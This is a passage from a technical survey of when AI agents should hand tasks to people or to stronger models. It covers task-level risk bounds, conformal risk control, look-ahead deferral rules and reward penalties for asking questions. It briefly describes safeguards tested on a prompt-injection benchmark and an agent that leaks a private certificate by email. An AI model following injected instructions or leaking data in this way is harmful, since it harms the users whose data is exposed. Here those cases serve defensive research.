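p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If a task has two steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in 81% of tasks when the steps are independent and in 85.5% when the correlation between their outcomes, ρ, is 0.5.

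Lin and colleagues measured this dependence on ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks. Both models they tested were more likely to get a step right if they had made no earlier mistake, and multiplying the success rates of individual steps overstated the risk at every trajectory length beyond a few steps. On chains of separate questions, the effect appeared in only one of four conditions, where it was barely present.

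For tasks with more than two steps, the correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the task risk, meaning the chance that at least one step fails. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, constructs two systems with three steps each. In both, each step fails half the time and each pair of steps fails together 27% of the time, but the task risk is 73% in one system and 96% in the other. If the steps were independent, it would be 87.5%.

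The product rule also overstates the risk of failure when the agent can correct its errors. If the agent opens the wrong purchase order but notices before paying, the task can still succeed. If it corrects four out of five errors in time, the chance of at least one lasting error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5%, instead of 39.5%.

One way to allow for this is to count a step as a failure only if the task can no longer succeed after it. Let λₜ be the probability that step t ruins a task that could still have succeeded until then. The reliability of the whole task is exactly

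R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

with no assumption of independence. But as Lin and colleagues point out, nobody can observe during a task whether success is still possible. Estimating it is as hard as the original problem.

### Harm made of harmless steps

A series of actions can cause harm even if each one looks harmless, as in the report.csv example. *G-CARB* similarly describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. If every step counts as correct, the product rule gives a task risk of zero, and the 1.6 limit no longer applies.

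Labelling the email as the harmful step helps only if the company then counts harmful tasks rather than harmful steps. *G-CARB* reports on a safeguard tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results can contain malicious instructions. The safeguard used conformal risk control with a 5% limit on the share of harmful steps. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, 2.7% of steps were harmful, but 13.3% of tasks contained harm, the same as with no safeguard.

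The safeguard also needs access to the relevant history. Suppose 10% of outgoing emails are leaks, and nothing visible distinguishes them from the rest. A limit of 1% on harmful tasks then forces the safeguard to block at least 90% of the legitimate emails. In one set of constructed tasks, three versions of a safeguard stopped every leak but differed in how many harmless tasks they stopped. The version given only the current action stopped two thirds of them, the version given the entire history stopped a third, and the version given only the records connected to the outgoing data stopped none. On the AgentDojo tasks, however, picking the same number of earlier records at random worked about as well, so tracing the data may help only in cases like the constructed ones.

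### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated tasks

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for trajectories. Step calibration is ordinary calibration applied to single steps. A trajectory estimate is a running forecast of whether the whole task will succeed. It is calibrated if, at every step number, its probabilities match the final success rates of the tasks that reach that step.

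Their counterexample shows why the first property doesn't imply the second. A two-step task depends on a hidden coin toss. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the other, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in either version, so an agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated at both steps. Multiplying its estimates gives 25%, but the true chance of completing the task is 50% in the first version and zero in the second. Because the step estimates are the same in both versions, no way of combining them could be right in both.

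An agent could instead estimate λₜ, the chance that the next step fails given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Multiplying the success probabilities, 1 − λₜ, is valid, but the data for estimating λₜ quickly become scarce at later steps. If 5% of the surviving tasks fail at each step, only about 80 of 1,000 reach step 50 without an earlier failure.

Checking calibration separately at each step number matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when all steps are pooled. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by looking up articles, and asked it after every step for the probability that its final answer would be right. Across all steps, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed success rate was 12.5 percentage points. A standard recalibration reduced this to 2.8 points, but the gap at the worst step number was still 26 points. The agent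 was too confident late in the task, and the larger number of early steps hid this. A forecast based only on the step number had an overall gap of 4.6 points, smaller than the 12.5 points for the agent's unadjusted estimates. The agent used a model from 2024 and two thirds of its runs had exactly three steps, so these gaps may differ for newer agents or longer tasks.

Averaging uncertainty over a task hasn't worked well either. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this average separated failed tasks from successful ones for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer-service tasks. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An average can easily hide one very doubtful payment among 49 routine lookups.

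### Guarantees for the whole task

The simplest way to guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole task is to add up the risks of its steps. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the probabilities of an error at each step, even if the errors are dependent. To keep the task risk at or below 5% over 50 steps, the company can allow each step a risk of 0.1%. This requires a known maximum number of steps and a valid limit on the risk of each one.

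The drawback is a very cautious threshold. Under conformal risk control with a limit of 0.1%, the agent must defer every time unless it has at least 999 calibration cases for each step. Li notes that the product rule gives a slightly better guarantee if each limit also holds among the tasks that have had no earlier error. Over 50 steps, this stronger assumption raises the limit per step only from 0.1% to 0.1025%, so it is hardly worth making.

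The alternative is to treat the whole trajectory as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives each step a risk score Sⱼ, combines the scores into 1 − Π(1 − Sⱼ), and accepts a run if the result is below a threshold. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, as they would in the product rule, because conformal risk control sets the threshold from the outcomes of complete runs. The runs have to be exchangeable, but steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. A 5% limit can be set with as few as 19 runs.

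This method limits the share of all runs that the system accepts but that fail. As with single actions, it doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted runs, for the same reason. In one test, Opoku and Banahene made an agent's document searches and tool use less reliable partway through. The method kept accepted failures to 5.5% of all tasks, below the 8% target, by stopping 86.4% of tasks. About 40% of the tasks it accepted therefore failed (5.5% divided by 13.6%). A rule that looked only at the final answer accepted failures on 35.5% of all tasks because it couldn't detect a bad search earlier in the run. The test used scripted tools and no commercial language model, and the exact guarantee didn't apply because conditions changed after calibration.

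A score for the complete run also arrives too late to stop a payment made at step 30. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can go off during the run, but their theorem for it limits false alarms, not missed failures. *G-CARB* calibrates the stopping rule itself. It replays logged tasks, finds where each threshold would have stopped the agent, and counts any harm done before that point. With a 5% limit and Qwen2.5-14B, the version given randomly chosen earlier records reduced the share of harmed tasks from 13.3% to 3.5%. It stopped 51.5% of tasks, and the share the agent completed by itself fell from 43.6% to 16.8%. The replay is valid only if the safeguard does nothing until it stops the agent, since a warning or a request to try again would change the later steps.

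Ren and colleagues' robot asks for help when more than one next step remains plausible, and its guarantee also covers whole tasks. For each calibration task, the method finds the lowest confidence that the language model gave to the right option at any step. It then sets a single threshold so that, in the desired share of new tasks, the right option meets it at every step. The robot can apply this threshold one step at a time. The task can succeed only if the model proposes the right option at each step and the person chooses it when asked.

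The hardest step in a task determines how cautious the robot is at all the easy ones, so the robot asks more questions. If 50 steps were independent and equally hard, a 5% error limit for the task would allow only about 0.1% error at each step, the same as the union bound. With this method, the robot therefore asks fewer questions than under the union bound only to the extent that difficult steps occur in the same tasks.

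Li recommends calibrating all the steps together wherever one party controls them. For systems whose parts come from different suppliers, Li starts from the union bound and subtracts as much of the overlap between the stages' errors as an audit can prove. If two stages each fail on 5% of cases and fail together on 2%, the true risk is 8%, while the union bound gives 10%. At that rate, an auditor needs about 150 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure. Li tested this on a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Subtracting the proven overlap improved the certified limit by only 0.6% on average. Checking directly whether either stage had failed gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound, but a worse one than the union bound when the audit was too small.

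The guarantee in Li's method concerns prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one. A stage fails if its list omits the right answer. A system might escalate whenever the list doesn't contain exactly one answer. Under that rule, a stage that always lists every possible answer would never fail but would escalate every case. Li also ran classifiers on traffic from a different network, where every list omitted the right answer, even for a classifier whose top answer was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the lists were empty, so this rule would have sent nearly every case to a person. Li doesn't report escalation rates for the main experiments, so we don't know how much of reviewers' time the guarantee requires.

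### Interrupted, abandoned and repaired tasks

If the agent completes 30 of 50 steps and hands the invoice to the clerk for the rest, step coverage for the task is 60%. But if the log records only what the agent did, it contains 30 actions and one handoff, and step coverage calculated from it is 97%. Trajectory coverage is zero for this task, just as it would be if the agent had asked for one approval and done the other 49 steps itself. Only the autonomous share, weighted by time, fairly measures how much work the clerk had to take over.

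An agent that finds no matching purchase order and stops without paying has caused no harm, so its task risk is zero, but it hasn't finished the task. Trajectory coverage counts a task only if the agent finishes it without asking a question. If finishing weren't required, an agent could raise its coverage by quietly giving up. None of the risk measures includes the cost of leaving the invoice unpaid, so the company has to count abandoned tasks separately. Stopping is safe only if the earlier steps left things in order, which wasn't true for the travel agent that had already cancelled the flight.

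Repairs are harder to classify. Suppose the agent pays an invoice twice, and a clerk later notices the duplicate and recovers the money. The task contained an unacceptable action, but the company may have lost almost nothing. *G-CARB* still counts such harm after a repair, and notes that giving credit for repairs would require a different loss function. Its value could fall as the agent was allowed to continue, which conformal risk control doesn't permit. A company can use the stricter measure to set the threshold, so that the clerk's corrections don't hide the agent's errors, and report the money actually lost alongside it.

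### Full and partial abstention

An agent that is reliable for only the first 30 steps of a task can do those steps and hand off the rest. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) studies the equivalent choice for a model that predicts several future time steps at once. Under full abstention, the model gives either the whole forecast or none of it. Under partial abstention, it forecasts from the first step but can stop early. Under interval abstention, it can also start at a later step.

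If the model has to forecast a given share of all steps on average, the best partial rule picks the end point e that minimizes

ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₑ − γe,

where ρₜ is the expected loss at step t and γ is a reward for each step forecast, set high enough to reach the required coverage. Suppose γ is 2 and the expected losses over five days are 1, 1, 1, 7 and 1. The whole forecast has a loss of 11 and a reward of 10, so with the same reward per step full abstention would reject it. Partial abstention keeps the first three days, with a loss of 3 and a reward of 6. If the difficult day came first, partial abstention would reject everything, while interval abstention would keep the last four days.

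Across 24 datasets, partial abstention reduced the selective risk per forecast step by 7% compared with full abstention at the same target coverage, and interval abstention reduced it by another 2%. The second gain was small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval usually starts at the first step. Forecasting the same number of initial steps in every series did worse than all three abstention methods, so the benefit comes from choosing a different end point for each case.

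For the invoice agent, full abstention means deciding at the start who handles the invoice. In partial abstention, the agent matches the order and then hands over the payment. In interval abstention, the clerk resolves a difficulty at the start and the agent then continues. These options probably help agents too, but the 7% figure doesn't carry over. Stradiotti and colleagues assume that the model forecasts every step at once, rather than using each forecast to make the next, and a forecast that ends early leaves nothing to clean up. An agent's early actions affect the risk of its later ones, and a clerk who takes over at step 31 must first find out what happened in the previous 30.

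## Deferring now, later or not at all

The later a clerk takes over, the more the clerk has to catch up on, and the agent may already have done damage. An agent that can hand off at any step therefore has to choose the right moment. The threshold p\* compares losses at only a single step, so it can't determine when that moment is.

Suppose a supplier emails the company to announce a new bank account. The first step is to enter the account in the supplier file, and the second is to pay the next invoice. If the agent makes the entry, the expected loss at that step is only 1, the average cost of correcting a typing error. Handing the entry to a clerk, who phones the supplier first, costs 5. Under a rule that counts only the current step, the agent makes the entry because 1 is less than 5.

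Once an unchecked account is in the file, however, the payment looks routine, and step two has an expected loss of 20 whoever handles it. If the clerk phones the supplier before entering the account, that loss is 5. The total expected loss is therefore 5 + 5 = 10 if the agent hands off at the start and 1 + 20 = 21 if it continues.

The expected loss is highest at step two, but by then the clerk can no longer help. An agent that waits for the risk to become high would therefore hand off too late.

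### Comparing two futures

To choose correctly, the agent has to count what each choice does to later steps. Let V(s) be the lowest expected loss from state s to the end of the task, assuming the best choice at every later step. Let A be the expected loss of the agent's own action at this step, and D the cost of deferring the step, including the reviewer's time and mistakes. Then

V(s) = min{ A + E[V(s′) | act], D + E[V(s′) | defer] },

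where s′ is the next state. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The agent should defer now if

D − A < E[V(s′) | act] − E[V(s′) | defer].

The left side is the extra loss from deferring at this step, and the right side is the later loss that deferring prevents. In the bank account example, they are 5 − 1 = 4 and 20 − 5 = 15. The step-by-step rule treats the right side as zero, which is correct only if the choice doesn't affect the expected loss at later steps.

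V also includes any later deferrals, so the alternative to deferring now is to act and keep the option of deferring later. Suppose the agent can't match an invoice, and a handoff carries a loss of 6. Opening one more document carries a loss of 0.1 and settles the matter in eight cases out of ten. In the other two, paying anyway has an expected loss of 50. If the agent opens the document and then finishes alone whatever it finds, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.1, so a rule that compares only this option with a handoff would defer immediately. If the agent opens the document and hands off only if the doubt remains, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.3.

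The agent can compute V by working backwards from the last step, but only if it has a model of how each choice changes the state. In practice, it has to learn that model.

### Learning the comparison from past records

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, use medical records to estimate the outcomes of deferring now and of waiting. They consider a hospital that has a fixed treatment policy, which a computer learned elsewhere, and records of how its own doctors treated patients. Their method identifies when a doctor should choose the next treatment.

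The method first estimates the probabilities of different patient responses to each treatment, separately for each time step because a disease can change. Limited records leave these estimates uncertain, so the method draws many sets of probabilities that fit the data. For each set, it works backwards from the last step and compares deferring now with waiting at least one more step before deferring. It recommends deferral if deferring now is better by more than a fixed penalty c in a large enough share of the sets.

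The table compares this method with a one-step version that considers only the immediate outcome. Higher values are better, and the percentages are the shares of steps deferred.

| Data | Machine alone | Expert alone | One-step version | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
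| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

In the synthetic data, the machine makes its bad choices in three states that are harmless themselves but lead to a harmful one. With no penalty for deferring, the one-step version deferred only in the harmful state. Its best result came from deferring every time, which left every decision to the expert. On the diabetes simulator, the one-step and look-ahead versions performed almost equally well, because treatment effects show up quickly there. Looking ahead helped much more for HIV, where the virus evolves in response to the drugs.

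Accounting for uncertainty about the model also mattered on the HIV data. When Joshi and colleagues used a single possible world instead of many, the value fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first case and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the second. The change made little difference on the other two datasets.

The method can also tell the doctor where the uncertainty about the final outcome comes from. It carries the uncertainty at each step forward to the end and splits the total variance into two parts:

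Var(outcome) = E[Var(outcome | world)] + Var(E[outcome | world]).

The first part is chance, which would remain even if the true probabilities were known. The second comes from not knowing which world is the real one, and more data would reduce it. For one simulated diabetes patient, the second part was only 1% of the total, so collecting more records would have helped little.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the expert acts as in the records, each deferral lasts one step, and the penalty for deferring never changes. The clinician in the diabetes experiment was a computer policy, and the HIV values are estimates from past cases, since nobody treated patients according to these rules.

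### Switching control back and forth

Taking over and handing back also cost something, which a charge per deferred step doesn't capture. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, therefore separate the loss from the action, the cost of having a particular person or machine in control, and the cost of switching. Their model has two layers. The first determines who acts and what they do, and the second determines how the world responds. If d had control in the previous step and d′ gets it now, the lowest expected cost from state s onward is

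v(s, d) = min over d′ of { k(d′) + x(d, d′) + Σ p(a | s, d′) · (c(s, a) + E[v(s′, d′)]) }.

Here k is the cost of control, x is the cost of switching, p(a | s, d′) is the probability that d′ takes action a, and c is the loss from that action.

Suppose the clerk has just handled step two of an invoice and will be needed again at step four. Letting the agent do step three would save the clerk 1 unit of time. If each switch takes 2 units, handing control to the agent and taking it back would take 4, so the clerk should do step three as well.

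The two layers also make learning more efficient. An algorithm can learn how the world responds from everybody's actions, and learn separately how each person behaves. A company with ten clerks, for example, could pool what it learns about invoices and keep a separate record for each clerk. In simulated driving, this approach had clearly lower regret than a standard algorithm for ten human-machine pairs, but about the same for a single pair. In both cases, the regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. The algorithm learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and the human in heavy traffic.

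Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that the human and the machine never change their behaviour, and that the world has a finite list of states. The driving task had about 1,900 states. The state of a language-model agent includes everything it has read so far, so listing all its possible states is impractical.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) jointly train the machine and the rule that decides whether it or the human acts. They train first on recordings of the human driving alone, then with the human and machine sharing control. They include the second stage because people may behave differently when control keeps switching.

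The simulated human picks the adjacent position with the lowest penalty and always overlooks one kind of obstacle. In one test, the human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass, and together they did better than either alone. In another test, the human also failed to notice cars at the moment of taking over. A system with a fixed machine policy handed over control to avoid a stone, and the human then drove into danger from a nearby car. The jointly trained system learned to keep control at that point. A clerk who takes over an invoice halfway through may similarly miss something at first.

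The model assumes that the human reacts only to the current state, so it leaves out fatigue and memory. Training used 60,000 recorded drives and another 100,000 to 200,000 drives with shared control, far more than any clerk could supply. Straitouri and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### When waiting is worth it

Some handoffs are final. The handoff threshold taken earlier from Shaikh's self-escalation model of August 2026, (1 − q) + γ/L, left out the cost of the small model's remaining work. In the full model, each step by the small model costs κ. It updates p, the probability that its answer will be wrong, as it writes, and can pass the question to the larger model at any point. As before, q is the larger model's success rate, γ the cost of the handoff and L the loss from a wrong answer. A myopic rule compares handing off now with finishing alone. At step t of T, it hands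 off when

p > (1 − q) + γ/L − (T − t)κ/L.

The optimal rule compares handing off with taking one more step and choosing again:

V_t(p) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(p′)] },

where p′ is the next estimate. At the last step, the alternative to a handoff is to give the answer, with an expected loss of pL.

One more step doesn't change the estimate on average, but it can help the agent decide whether to hand off. An estimate of 40% might move to 20% or 60% with equal probability, and the agent can then continue at 20% or hand off at 60%.

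Shaikh simulated questions that the small model answers correctly 60% of the time and the larger one 90% of the time. Each answer took 40 steps, with penalties of 0.002 per step, 0.15 for a handoff and 1 for a wrong answer. The myopic rule's threshold at the first step was a 17% probability of failure, so it handed off 62% of the questions almost immediately. The optimal rule required a probability between 92% and 98% until the last step, when its threshold dropped to 25%. The average penalty per question, counting computing and errors, was 0.195 under the myopic rule and 0.151 under the optimal one. A constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, gave 0.153, so most of the improvement came from avoiding a bad threshold and very little from changing it over time.

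Handing off early can also be the best rule. When Shaikh raised the penalty for each step to 0.02, the optimal threshold triggered an immediate handoff at every point in the first half of the answer.

All of this depends on p being well calibrated. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of questions the agent handed off fell from 47% to 37%, even though it needed more help.

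The analysis also assumes that the larger model does equally well no matter how late it takes over. This is reasonable for a half-written answer, which the larger model can discard, but not for a half-finished series of payments. If each step by the small model lowered the larger model's chance of success by one percentage point, the loss from delaying a handoff by one step would rise from 0.002 to 0.012.

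A test with real models supports stopping early when the work is disposable. Shaikh used 257 short programming tasks to test a small coding model, which solved 62.3% of them alone, and a larger model, which solved 80.9%. Handing off to the larger model an average of 29% of the way into an answer raised the success rate to 74.7% without increasing the total number of tokens (units of text) the two models generated. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding took about 40% more tokens for a similar result. The comparison counts tokens from both models equally, which understates the real cost of using the larger one. The test also used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the optimal rule is better in practice.

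### Deferring single steps to a larger model

ReDAct, the April 2026 system that passes uncertain steps to a larger model, uses a simpler rule. Its threshold is constant, and it does not estimate how acting or deferring would affect later steps.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of tasks. Passing about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2 raised this to 80.8%, at a total cost of about $16 for 400 tasks. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3% and cost about $45.

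Picking the steps at random, however, already gave 77.0%, so about 70% of the improvement came from having some help from a better model, whenever it arrived. With 400 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the remaining gap of 3.8 points could be chance. But choosing steps by uncertainty beat random choice with every pair of models that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried, which is stronger evidence than this one comparison. The results don't show that the combination is better than GPT-5.2 alone, and on the maze tasks it was worse, at 95.0% compared with 99.0%.

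These results used perplexity to measure uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of its chosen action. To test how well it detects mistakes, Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from practice tasks as right or wrong. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. Perplexity scored 0.684. Another measure, the average entropy of the model's word choices, scored slightly higher at 0.710 but led to fewer completed tasks. The difference is small, but it fits the theory, because the steps where the small model is wrong aren't always the ones where help does the most good.

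On the household tasks, most deferrals came late. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that when the small model is failing a task, it becomes more uncertain as it goes further in the wrong direction. The late help still rescued many tasks, which suggests that most of the earlier mistakes in them were recoverable. In the bank account example, an agent that deferred this late would bring in the clerk after the unchecked account was already in the file.

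### When uncertainty becomes informative

To defer early, an agent needs early warning that it may fail. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents get such a warning on long research tasks, where they search the web and read pages to answer hard questions. Five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, made up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. At every step, the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence, its perplexity and three other measures based on word probabilities.

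At the end of an attempt, stated confidence separated failures from successes well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining all five signals worked no better than stated confidence alone. An agent in use would also have trouble telling when it is halfway, because it doesn't know in advance how long the task will take.

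Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. One question asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence was 70% on its first search and had fallen to 55% by its fourth, which led it to the right man. The early confidence scores were for searches it later dropped. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 switches.

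Hard questions could cause both the switching and the poor signals, so Li and colleagues also compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the hardest questions, the AUROC was 0.49 just before the last switch and 0.74 five steps after it.

A weakness of the main experiment is that the agents estimated how likely the next action was to find something relevant, rather than how likely the final answer was to be right. But two other versions used estimates about the final answer, and they showed the same late rise for the one model tested on two of the question sets.

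### Why retrying worked, and when it can't

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence. The first pauses the agent whenever its confidence drops below 80%, so that it can reflect and plan again. The second lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, restarts the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, retrying gave more correct answers than pausing with both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

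One reason is that warnings during the task were mostly uninformative. Of the attempts with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all attempts. Of those with confidence below 80% at the end, 95% had failed. Agents on these tasks also change direction by themselves, so a forced pause adds little and may interrupt a search that was about to recover. And because searching doesn't change anything in the world, a failed attempt wastes only the steps it took.

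That last condition doesn't hold for payments. If the agent pays a forged invoice and then reports low confidence, the 1,000 is already gone, and the agent might pay again on a second attempt. The travel agent that cancelled a flight before finding a replacement couldn't start again either, because the original seat no longer existed.

The invoice company can keep some of the benefit by putting the irreversible step last. The agent would first do its reading and matching, state its confidence in the result, and repeat that work if its confidence was low. If its confidence stayed low, it would hand the invoice to the clerk before any money was sent. By then it would have settled on an answer, so its confidence might be nearly as informative as at the end of a research task, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

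Early warnings may work better on tasks that require irreversible actions partway through. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which agents create and change files, the halfway AUROC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents also changed direction less often, an average of 2.1 times per attempt. Li and colleagues suggest that lasting changes commit an agent to its path, which makes its early confidence more relevant to the result. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't test mid-task interventions on TerminalBench.

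A second model that monitors the agent might also help. On BrowseComp, a monitor that looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches reached an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

As in learning to defer, deciding whether to hand off a task requires predicting both whether the agent would fail and whether the recipient would succeed. In Shaikh's programming test, the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so handing over those 43 would have gained nothing.

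## Agents that learn when to ask for help

The rules so far decide when to defer by comparing estimated probabilities and losses. An agent can instead learn when to ask by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, receives a reward that measures how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Asking a person becomes one more action, alongside opening a file or sending a payment. If the reward counted only correct outcomes, the agent would ask about everything, so designers subtract a price k for each question:

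reward = value of the outcome − k × (number of questions).

### How the price sets the asking rate

Suppose the clerk always knows the right answer, so asking turns a wrong payment into a right one. With the usual values of −1,000 for a wrong payment and 10 for a right one, the clerk's answer improves the outcome by 1,010 whenever the agent would have been wrong. A well-trained agent then asks when the probability of error exceeds k / 1,010.

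Suppose also that 60% of invoices have a 0.1% chance of error, 30% have a 1% chance, 8% have a 5% chance and 2% have a 40% chance. The actual cost to the company of each question is 2. The last column of the table adds the cost of the questions to the losses from wrong payments.

| Price in training (k) | Asks above this chance of error | Invoices it asks about | Invoices paid wrongly | Real loss per invoice |
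|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 40% | 0.06% | 1.41 |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 0.36% | 3.84 |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 0.76% | 7.72 |
| 500 | 50% | 0% | 1.56% | 15.76 |

The best penalty for asking a question is the question's true cost. A penalty of 0.5 produces an agent that always asks, and a penalty of 500 produces one that never does. Never asking costs the company far more than always asking, and it is easy to cause by accident, because a reward of 1 for a right payment and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 per question, is equivalent to a penalty of about 100 on the scale above.

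The stated price can also differ from the effective one. *PACT* (2026), which trains a robot assistant, gives a reward of 1 for rightly staying silent and −1 for wrongly staying silent. A necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one −c. If u is the chance that a question is necessary, asking is worth u − c on average and silence is worth 1 − 2u. The robot should therefore ask when

u > (1 + c) / 3.

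Even if there is no penalty for asking (c = 0), the robot asks only when the chance that a question is needed exceeds one third, because it loses the reward of 1 for staying silent if it asks unnecessarily. At c = 2 it never asks. A threshold of one third may be reasonable for household chores, but it would be far too high for payments.

A high penalty for asking may also keep an agent from learning to ask well. An untrained agent asks vague questions and makes poor use of the answers, so it gains little from asking. If the penalty exceeds that small gain, the agent stops asking before its questions improve.

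### What a higher price does in practice

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports that penalizing a language model's questions removed nearly all the bad ones, but also 70% of the good ones. The penalties were larger for questions that took the user more effort. The average number of questions fell from 4.65, of which 2.39 were good, to 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. Adding a small bonus for useful interactions raised the number of good questions only to 1.02.

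*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that can consult a stronger model, and varies the price of consulting. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, does the work. At certain moments, such as when progress stalls or just before the agent submits its solution, a small controller decides whether to consult Gemini 3.1 Pro. The controller uses only three inputs, which together give 24 possible states: how far the task has progressed, whether the recent output contained an error, and whether it has already asked for advice. For each state, the controller learns the average final reward after consulting and after not consulting, then picks the option with the higher average.

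On 50 software repair tasks, the cheap model solved 18.0% on its own and the stronger model solved 62.0%. The table shows the results with the controller. A penalty of 0.10 means that consulting the stronger model at every opportunity would deduct roughly a tenth of the credit for solving one task.

| Price | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
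| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

Sowietzki and colleagues calculated the policies for the two higher help penalties from training records they had collected at the lowest penalty, so training each one separately might have given different results.

When the agent asked for help mattered as much as how often it asked. An agent that consulted at random moments did so 2.53 times per task and solved only 28.0% of tasks. When the system's own language model chose the moments, the agent consulted 0.41 times per task and solved 29.3%. On a more varied set of command-line tasks, however, a simple rule of consulting at the start, at the end and when progress stalled worked as well as the learned controller.

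The agent also has to use the answer. In 58% of the software tasks that still failed with the learned controller, the main problem was that the cheap model ignored relevant advice. A reward based only on final outcomes would train the controller to ask less often in such situations, even though the fault is in how the model handles the answer.

When the penalty for asking a question is higher, an agent may search more for the answer itself instead of guessing. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a missing fact has a 60% chance of being in the company's records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

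Wang and colleagues also show why an agent shouldn't be judged by how rarely it asks. In another example, the agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. This lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%, because the agent asks earlier.

If an agent asks several questions before it finishes, the final reward doesn't show which of them helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore rewards each question separately. The reward depends on how much the reply to the question raises the probability that a second, unchanging model gives to the right final answer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses fixed amounts instead. It deducts 2 for answering too early or for still asking on the last turn, and 0.8 for a question that doesn't address any missing information.

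### Learning from the answers

A person's answer can also help the agent manage without asking next time. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a group of language-model agents to choose between endorsing an existing solution, writing a new one and deferring to an expert, which was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than a person. Deferring carried the largest penalty. Reinforcement learning alone reduced deferrals on school mathematics questions from 29% of decisions to 26%. When the models also trained on the expert's solutions, deferrals fell to 17% and accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.9%. On a test of general knowledge, adding the expert's solutions cut deferrals from 15% to 5%. Most of the decline in deferrals therefore came from the agents needing less help.

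Robotics researchers developed this idea much earlier. A learner that only copies recordings of an expert can fail badly after one small mistake, because it reaches situations the recordings don't cover. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for the situations it reaches, and the learner is trained again on those answers. This takes a lot of the expert's time, so later versions query the expert more selectively. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the learner will depart from the expert's behaviour. ThriftyDAgger queries the expert when a situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, and keeps the number of interruptions within a set limit.

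### Learning without fatal mistakes

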